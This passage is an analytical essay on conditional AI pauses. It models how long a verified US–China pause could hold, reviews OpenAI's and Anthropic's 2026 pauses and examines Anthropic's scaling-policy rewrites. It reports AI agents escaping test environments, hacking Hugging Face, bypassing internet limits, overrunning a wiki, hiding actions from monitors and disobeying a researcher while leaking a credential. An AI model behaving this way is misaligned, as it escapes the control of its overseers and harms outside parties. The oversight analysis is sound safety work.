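Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the summit to talk about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry also gave November as the date for the next round (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The September announcement set no starting date for the channel and left open which incidents it would cover and what each side would have to share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

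Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect modest results. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

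The agreed channel would let one government warn the other about an accident, but neither could use it to check that the other had stopped training. The Institute for Progress would like the dialogue to also cover which verification tools each government would use.

### How long a verified pause can last

Suppose the two countries did agree to a verified pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan works out how long it could hold.

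He starts from the 12 months that a follower six months behind needs to overtake a leader that pauses alone. Catching up takes that long because the follower gets about 81% of its initial progress by copying, and as it gets closer there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With δ at about 0.13 and u at 3.9, the formula gives 12 months. This is no evidence that a real leader has a year, because Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and chose the copying rate to match.

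If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but in Gan's model their compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips, so it catches up faster and the leader has less time to notice and respond.

Gan then asks when a country gains by cheating. In his example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and successful cheating 3.2. A country that is caught in time ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2(1 - p) + 1.0p, which is less than 2.5 once p is above about 32%. The shorter the catch-up time, the more intensive the monitoring has to be to reach 32%. Neither country will accept monitoring that is a burden of more than 1.5, its gain from avoiding the race.

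| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 just before month 19, after which the countries won't keep up the agreement. That date depends on invented payoffs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until about month 32, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. Preparation also matters, since the limit moves from month 18.9 to 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its own programme, and to 10.9 if it needs two. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement becomes more valuable to them and can last until month 25.5.

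More closely matched rivals have less time for an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at Gan's baseline monitoring cost.

Even a working agreement would be fragile. Monitoring that catches 32% of cheating in time is enough to deter a government that weighs the payoffs as Gan does, but a government that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Catching 90% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but inspections can reveal military or commercial secrets too, which is one reason arms control agreements are rare.

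A threat to restart deters cheating only if the country making it would carry it out. When Gan replaces his milder risks with those of the forecasters' scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat is not credible. After about six months of safety research, the risk of racing falls enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

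The decay in this model comes from the growing stock of chips. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to keep the chips and monitor them, partly because they thought this was more politically viable.

### Algorithms, published weights and dependence

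Better algorithms also weaken verification. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, so the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips would soon be far too loose. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. The treaty would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues say this would normally be a bad idea, but they fear that governments would otherwise eventually have to monitor consumer computers.

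A halt cannot undo the release of model weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A violator can always start from the best published model, so each stronger release permanently shortens the breakout time. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. It expects that Chinese organisations will be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

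Economic dependence on AI makes stopping more expensive every year. MIRI's team points out that the usual precedents for stopping, such as the bans on biological weapons and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mostly concern technologies with modest short-term benefits. AI will probably be extremely useful to economies and armies well before its development has to stop.

A halt on training alone would leave existing services running, so dependence matters less if the halt comes early. If it comes after a dangerous system is in wide use, somebody has to remove that system from banks, hospitals and power grids, whose staff may no longer know how to work without it. Suppose this lowers the value of stopping by 5 in either world. A pause is then worth +15 in the hard world and -15 in the easy one, so it is justified only if the probability of the hard world is above 1/2, instead of 1/3.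 Operators can limit this loss by keeping a way to work without the AI, as the grid company in the earlier example could have done by keeping its old control rooms.

### Who holds the switch

An authority that can stop AI development everywhere would track chips, monitor training and watch researchers, and a government could turn these powers against its opponents. MIRI's team rates the risk of a bad permanent political order under its own plan as medium, but rates the plan's risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low.

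The treaty proposal argues that continuing AI development would be worse, because whoever controlled the first aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, would have unrivalled power. It would also limit abuse by sharing control among several countries, defining the authority's powers narrowly and making its work public. This argument is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon. It is weaker for someone who expects slower progress spread over many companies, because the treaty would then definitely concentrate power in order to prevent a concentration that might not happen.

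A second worry is that officials would use the switch too readily. In the running example, if officials stop development in 80% of hard worlds, having the switch is better than not having it unless they also stop development in more than about 69% of easy worlds. But this assumes that a mistaken pause causes a loss of 10 and eventually ends. If officials kept control long after the danger had passed, the loss could be much larger.

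Governments already intervene without much preparation. Nolan reports that the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came with few rules and little transparency. New York has paused permits for the largest new data centres, and 14 states are considering moratoria. The Institute for Progress fears that a frightened public would demand more measures of this kind, which would block useful AI along with dangerous research. It therefore thinks careful preparation would help prevent hasty bans, though it also warns against creating a regulator that a small group of companies could capture. Whether preparation restrains officials or encourages them to intervene depends largely on the terms of the powers they are given. A power that lapses unless a legislature renews it, and that officials can use only when a published condition is met, is harder to abuse than a general authority to intervene.

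## Pausing and resuming: what happened in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work because of something their models had done or might be able to do. Each pause had a trigger and a response, and someone had to decide when it could end, so they show how a conditional strategy works in practice.

### Pausing a single model

Two of OpenAI's pauses covered only one model. In May an internal research model working on a mathematical proof proposed taking another team's work. The researcher told it twice to write the proof itself. The model agreed but still tried to take the other team's work, and in the process published the researcher's access credential. Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled all staff credentials as a precaution and took the model out of service for two weeks.

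OpenAI also suspended access to the long-running model whose failures existing tests had missed. It then built new tests from those failures, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). These tests are a sensible basis for a release condition because they come from actual behaviour. The danger is that a model learns to pass those particular tests.

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing and for describing the case in detail. But he argues that if a model gets round its instructions whenever that helps it finish a task, extra safeguards make incidents rarer without making the model aligned.

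### The Hugging Face incident

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, the agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) doesn't name. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on the 16th, and OpenAI concluded on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

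There were earlier warning signs. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical review of the company's account, notes that during training the models had been probing their surroundings and communicating with each other more and more often, and argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught this. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its biggest training runs, and did not monitor all the training and testing in which models used tools. A trigger based on how often models probed their surroundings might have fired before anyone was harmed.

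After its emergency halt to models that could run code or reach the internet, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that the company didn't pause all research, training or products. OpenAI moved safety research to the newly secured systems first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety.

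OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has some rules for such cases, in a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's public explanation of the pause, doesn't cite any rule that required it. OpenAI presents the pause as a choice to take the time it needed to improve its safeguards.

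That explanation also gives a second reason for slowing down, based on a written threshold: the "cannot rule out" finding of 7 August about Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI told the White House voluntarily and kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

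OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The large run's hold lasted 39 days if it began when OpenAI traced the break-in on 20 July. Four days after the restart, the company announced that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI published some of its evidence on 1 September, including tests in which models faced very hard or impossible hacking tasks and could try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A release condition for alignment needs this kind of evidence about behaviour. But the large run was for future versions of Astra, and good results from one version are weak evidence about the next.

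### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, another research model got around its internet restrictions. It was supposed to identify the author of a blog post without live internet access, but it found a gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

Reports give different dates for the start of the pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), gives 20 September. According to OpenAI's October statement, training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which also points to 20 September.

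The cause of the pause is disputed too. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to the incidents in its headline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own report ties it to the escape on 20 September.

Detection worked well, with OpenAI's monitoring raising an alert 12 minutes after the event and a human reviewer confirming it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer confirmed it. If this alert had top priority, they missed OpenAI's 30-minute deadline by about two hours.

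OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, along with any other use of them with tools. It set the conditions for resuming only after the event that triggered the pause. Before resuming, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and have its systems attacked again to look for others. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour.

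For the second part of the condition, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a harder route.

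Training restarted on 1 October without internet access. The public did not learn what OpenAI had tested until 23 October, when the company published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Anyone who thought the evidence too weak could therefore object to it only three weeks after training had resumed.

A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The findings came from a pilot review earlier in the year, so they don't show that OpenAI resumed too soon, but they do show why a company's word that it has fixed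 a problem is a poor condition for lifting a pause.

By November OpenAI had a central system, Control Room, that can stop any research task. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that models stop within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that the AI monitor can order the stop itself. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers, which should prevent a repeat of the failed automatic stop. Control Room helps less when staff are unsure whether to stop a run, because the 35 seconds start only after a person or the monitor decides to intervene.

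### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI also shelved a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. Earlier that month it had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date and named that same ability as a special focus.

One disappointing version is weak evidence that alignment is hard, since a single training run can go wrong whether alignment is hard or easy. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the press reported the delay. Either the problem was fairly easy to correct or OpenAI had trained the model to do better on its tests, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

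Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it delayed the model to allow more time to meet the safety criteria for release. A release criterion is easier to enforce than a promise to pause, because the company doesn't have to interrupt anything. But it doesn't prevent harm inside the company. The May incident and both escapes involved models that OpenAI was using, testing or training internally.

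### Anthropic's partial pauses

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. The company had halted outside cyber evaluations on 23 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The rest of its training continued.

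In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Five months later it stopped some work anyway, because its own tests had caused incidents. By November it had suspended some tests that gave models internet access and delayed a stage of pretraining, the first phase of building a model, to strengthen security.

### What set the pauses off

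| Pause | Trigger | Set in advance? | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI cited no rule | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release; its largest planned run | Smaller runs, tests and products | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capability in Astra | Yes | Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Astra work that did | Until each workload met them |
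| OpenAI, September | Escape from internet restrictions | Only for stopping the run itself | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor behaviour in tests | Release criteria | One release | Work on a replacement | About seven weeks |
| Anthropic, from July | Break-ins during evaluations | No promise to pause | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Other training | Several weeks for the training |

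Incidents set off more of these pauses than written thresholds did, and companies don't always disclose the incidents. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it hadn't disclosed the episode.

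Twice in three months, OpenAI stopped most of the work on its best models within days and accepted delays to its research. This is evidence that a leading company can interrupt its own training. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and customers kept access to their products throughout. The pauses were too short to test whether a company can go on holding back while rivals catch up, which would take a year or more.

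### Why a longer pause needs a different release condition

OpenAI ended its September pause by repairing its containment, which a competent team can do whether alignment is easy or hard. That was reasonable because a gap in containment had triggered the pause. But if evidence of misalignment triggers a pause, the same repairs would not address the reason for it.

In the running example, an alarm at the middle cut-off raises the probability of the hard world from 30% to 63%, and a pause is worthwhile as long as this probability is above 1/3. If continuing the pause has the same gains and losses as starting it, the developer should resume only on evidence that is at least 3.4 times as likely in the easy world as in the hard one. For example, if models pass a test in 90% of easy worlds, they would have to fail it in about three-quarters of hard worlds for a pass to justify resuming. If the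 pause is worth +200 in the hard world, the ratio has to be at least 34.

Repairing a network gap has a ratio of about 1, so the probability stays at 63%. A test of how models behave when they could break the rules, like the one Astra did so well on, might have a higher ratio. But nobody knows how often a misaligned model would pass such a test, and a model that recognised the test might pass every time.

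A pause prompted by evidence that alignment is hard might also last a long time because the developer can't meet the release condition. OpenAI met its September condition in 11 days, so it never had to choose between continuing to wait and weakening the condition. Developers may soon face that choice. Exame, citing Axios's interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable means of controlling them exist. Neither company has announced such a limit for its next generation of models.

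### A checklist for release conditions

1. Write the condition before the trigger can fire, which OpenAI didn't do in September.

2. Match the condition to the trigger. If a gap in security caused the pause, closing the gap and searching for others may be enough. If the model's behaviour caused it, the condition must include evidence about behaviour.

3. Estimate how often a model would pass in the easy world and in the hard one. If the two figures are close, passing the test gives no reason to resume.

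4. Use tests that the company hasn't trained the model on, including some based on the original failure and some in unfamiliar settings.

5. List the assumptions behind the decision to resume, and stop again if one of them fails. OpenAI's safety case in September assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong.

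6. Argue for safety in the setting where work will resume. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to a given context, so an argument about customers using a finished model doesn't cover an unfinished one in training. OpenAI published its own proposal for safety documentation within training on 28 September, during its pause.

7. Have somebody outside the company check the repairs before work resumes. Evaluators embedded in the company could do this.

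8. Publish the evidence when work resumes or earlier, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

9. Test the stopping procedure, including who gives the order when staff disagree. The next alert may come within weeks, as it did in September.

10. Resume in steps, starting with small runs and safety research, and decide whether the model that caused the pause should ever return.

11. State what happens if nobody can meet the condition. The pause should continue by default, and any change to the condition should need the consent of someone who doesn't profit from an early restart.

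## Keeping the promise when rivals do not stop

A company makes its promise to pause before it has to act on it. The promise takes effect once the company has built an unusually capable model, when pausing would lose it the most sales and give its rivals the best chance to overtake it. The company then has more reason than ever to continue, and it can usually rewrite the promise.

### A promise worth making but not worth keeping

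In the running example, an alarm at the middle cut-off raises the probability of the hard world to 63%, and pausing is then worth +8.9 to society. Suppose the company counts only half of the hard-world benefit (+10 instead of +20), because much of the harm would fall on other people, and pausing loses it 10 in sales and market position in either world. Pausing is then worth 0.63 × 10 - 10 = -3.7 to the company.

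The company might still be happy to make the promise. If an alarm sounds, keeping the promise loses the company 3.7, and the probability of an alarm is 38%, so the expected loss is 1.4. If the promise earns 2 in goodwill from recruits, customers and regulators, making it is worth 0.6. But once the alarm sounds, the company already has the goodwill and would do better to break its word. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the planner who adopts it will later want to abandon it.

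The company will keep its promise only if it expects to lose more than 3.7 by breaking it, for instance through fines, resignations or lost trust. That figure rises to 8.7 if the new model is so valuable that the company would lose 15 by pausing.

### What Anthropic promised

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would compare each new model during training with any model that already needed ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. If Anthropic couldn't protect a finished model, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights,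 though it expected to need such steps rarely.

Anthropic had two ways out of this promise. One was an escape clause, which Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, trace through the versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version extended it to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

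Anthropic could also get out of a commitment by amending the policy, which needed only the board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. It did this several times. In 2024, after finding that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security need not withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came far more from many users getting around its filters than from a few employees stealing model weights. These reasons are plausible, but both changes made the policy easier to meet.

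### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its Opus 4.6 model couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Under the company's policy at the time, crossing that threshold would have obliged it to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that had neither the threshold nor the obligation.

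Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic hadn't yet faced this situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

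Besides the ambiguous evidence about biological risk, Anthropic's announcement cited Washington's turn against regulation and the company's doubt that it could meet the highest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

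Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved protecting model weights against theft by states to the recommendations, which it says it can't commit to following alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

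Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of them almost three months early by building an automated system that searches for ways round its filters against biological weapons. Goals like this can push a company to build safeguards, and they are much easier to keep than a promise to pause because meeting them doesn't give rivals a lead.

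### When Anthropic still promises to delay

What remains of the promise to pause is in an appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The table paraphrases this remaining commitment.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
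| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table doesn't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and some have weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. Even if it delays when it is clearly ahead, it may resume as soon as a rival catches up, whether or not the model is any safer.

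The burden of proof has moved too. Under version 2.2, Anthropic followed the rule-out standard, so uncertainty led to stronger safeguards. Under the appendix, it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and that uncertainty now leads to carrying on.

The promises to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic clarified in April and revised in July. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if progress passes the doubling test described earlier. The July revision excludes cases in which AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors fully offset the gain, because Anthropic reasons that progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate further. Anthropic both sets the definition and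 judges whether a model meets it.

Since April, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so. It was already free to do that, so the statement adds no obligation.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Holden Karnofsky defends the rewrite partly by repeating his arguments that rigid promises distort risk assessments and that a lone pause in the grey zone would look like crying wolf. He also says he always wanted voluntary promises to build a consensus that would lead to regulation. His 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment suggested an escape clause for a company whose rival wasn't following the same rules and was close to building more capable models. He expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally as companies learned from it. Still, he accepts that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus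 did to resist the Sirens, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. He doesn't object to Karnofsky's own statements, but he complains that none of those employees said the promise depended on other companies making the same one. He says Anthropic could easily have written that condition into the policy. He thinks a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change its commitment at any time.

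Another critic says people relied on the promise and even made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in this but is surprised by how few critics say who promised what to whom. Evan Hubinger replies that the original text did make clear when Anthropic would pause. He adds that he had always said the approach depended on governments turning such policies into law, which he now considers extremely unlikely. One commenter complains that hardly anyone mentioned the money at stake, including for Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

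Karnofsky is right that the policy always had an escape clause. But to use it, Anthropic would have had to point to a rival that was creating a serious risk, acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation. It amended the policy instead, which required none of this. Habryka's objection to Anthropic's power to amend the policy is therefore stronger than any objection to the escape clause. Another remedy for the distortion Karnofsky describes is to let someone outside the company decide whether the trigger has been met.

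The dispute is also about strategy. Habryka thinks AI safety advocates should have asked governments in 2023 to limit AI development. He roughly estimates that they instead put about 60% of their talent and funding into tests and conditional commitments, though others in the field think he overstates the share. Karnofsky draws the opposite lesson from the same years because political support for slowing AI fell well short of his hopes. He thinks this counts even more strongly against campaigns for an immediate pause.

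Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest statement of its limits is better than a promise it won't keep. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible warning to the world and a risk report isn't. They also fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs and offer nothing in return. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

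### Escape clauses are triggers too

In April 2025 OpenAI added its own escape clause, which says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition should stop two companies from lowering their standards together by each citing the other's weaker safeguards.

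OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival has released a system, and outsiders can check whether that has happened. Anthropic's old clause could apply when a rival was merely "on track" to pass a threshold, a forecast that outsiders could not easily dispute.

An escape clause can therefore give false alarms, and the company that decides when it applies benefits from them. In the running example, if the company wrongly invokes the clause after half of the alarms at the middle cut-off, the value of the trigger falls from 3.4 to 1.7. Invoking the clause does no harm if the company does so only when a careless rival really would make the pause useless.

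### Why a regulator can keep a rule that a company can't

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of technology speed limits shows when a rule can survive this problem. Suppose a regulator announces that it will cap a firm's scale at 2 for ten years, whatever it learns. If the results are excellent for three years, the regulator will want to raise the cap, and a firm that expects this won't believe the announcement.

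Under the adaptive speed limit, the cap always matches what the regulator currently wants, so the regulator never has to carry out a plan it has come to regret. The paper's Theorem 2 proves that no other scheme with the same worst-case guarantee for society has this property.

A company could copy this by setting itself a speed limit that moves with the evidence, but its incentives would differ from those of the regulator in the model, which counts society's losses. After an alarm in the running example, the pause is worth +8.9 to the regulator, which still wants it, and -3.7 to the company, which wants to continue. If the company sets its cap at whatever it would choose at the time, the cap will never forbid anything it wants to do, so the company will never want to break it. Anthropic's current policy on pausing comes close to this.

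A regulator can also fail because of rivals outside its reach. If a careless foreign competitor reduced the hard-world benefit of pausing from 20 to 5, the pause would be worth -0.5 even to society, and the regulator would abandon it. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the model has only one firm.

### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic has nevertheless accepted some losses that no rule required. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that this gives staff six more weeks to work on safety and security. The announcement came 11 days after a stock market debut that valued the company at $2 trillion, which later settled at around $1.3 trillion. Chief executive Dario Amodei called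 the delays costly but said the training delay wasn't a response to any particular danger.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, whereas the AI Futures Project proposed a lag of nine months. These steps are evidence of goodwill, but Anthropic chose their length and can end them whenever it likes.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The promise thus depends on Anthropic's own belief. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei would notice that he was wrong, or why he would then stop.

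### What outsiders can enforce

California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. But Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company can therefore leave its most demanding promises out of the document that the state enforces. California fines a company at most $1 million each time it breaks its framework, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value and unlikely to outweigh the loss from a long pause.

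Anthropic's policy provides for limited outside audits. A yearly review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were safe. Anthropic must commission a full outside review of its risk reports only in the narrow cases described earlier, though since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may publish their disagreements, but the company doesn't have to wait for them before it decides.

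Embedded evaluators see much more. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By November both companies had started working with them, but Mowshowitz objects that both give them less access than promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators can still weaken a company's control over the verdict, which addresses Karnofsky's worry about distorted assessments. They can warn the public that a trigger has fired, but the company still decides whether to stop.

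A promise to pause could partly enforce itself if it depends on rivals making the same promise. Suppose the company in the example loses only 4 by pausing when its competitors pause too, because its market position is safe. Pausing after an alarm is then worth 0.63 × 10 - 4 = +2.3 to the company, so it would keep its promise even without a penalty for breaking it. But each company has to be able to verify that the others have stopped, and governments face the same problem with each other.

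| Outside force | What it can do today | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws | Fine a company for breaking the framework it published for the law | Enforce a pause that the company left out |
| Audits and outside reviews | Check procedures and publish disagreements | Block a decision |
| Embedded evaluators | Watch the work from inside and report on it | Order a training run to stop |
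| Promises conditional on rivals | Give each company a reason to pause if it can see that the others have | Bind a company that doubts its rivals |

Amodei now wants legislation to fill these gaps. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. He thinks federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz agrees with him about liability and the states but suspects that a determined company could game required risk reports without much difficulty.

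Until such a law exists, companies can at least make their promises harder to drop. Under Anthropic's current rules, the board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, and a new version can take effect the day the company publishes it. The company could instead require the trust's consent to any weakening of the policy, announce the weakening six months ahead, and rule out changes once a model is close to a threshold. It could still reverse those rules, but it would have to do so in public and well before it stood to gain from the reversal.

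## What medicines regulation shows about staged approval and withdrawal

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the conditions for selling a medicine, so a drug company can't rewrite them when they become inconvenient, the way Anthropic rewrote its conditions for pausing. The FDA's decades of experience with staged tests, early stopping and provisional permissions show how parts of a conditional strategy work when a government enforces them.

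### Trial phases

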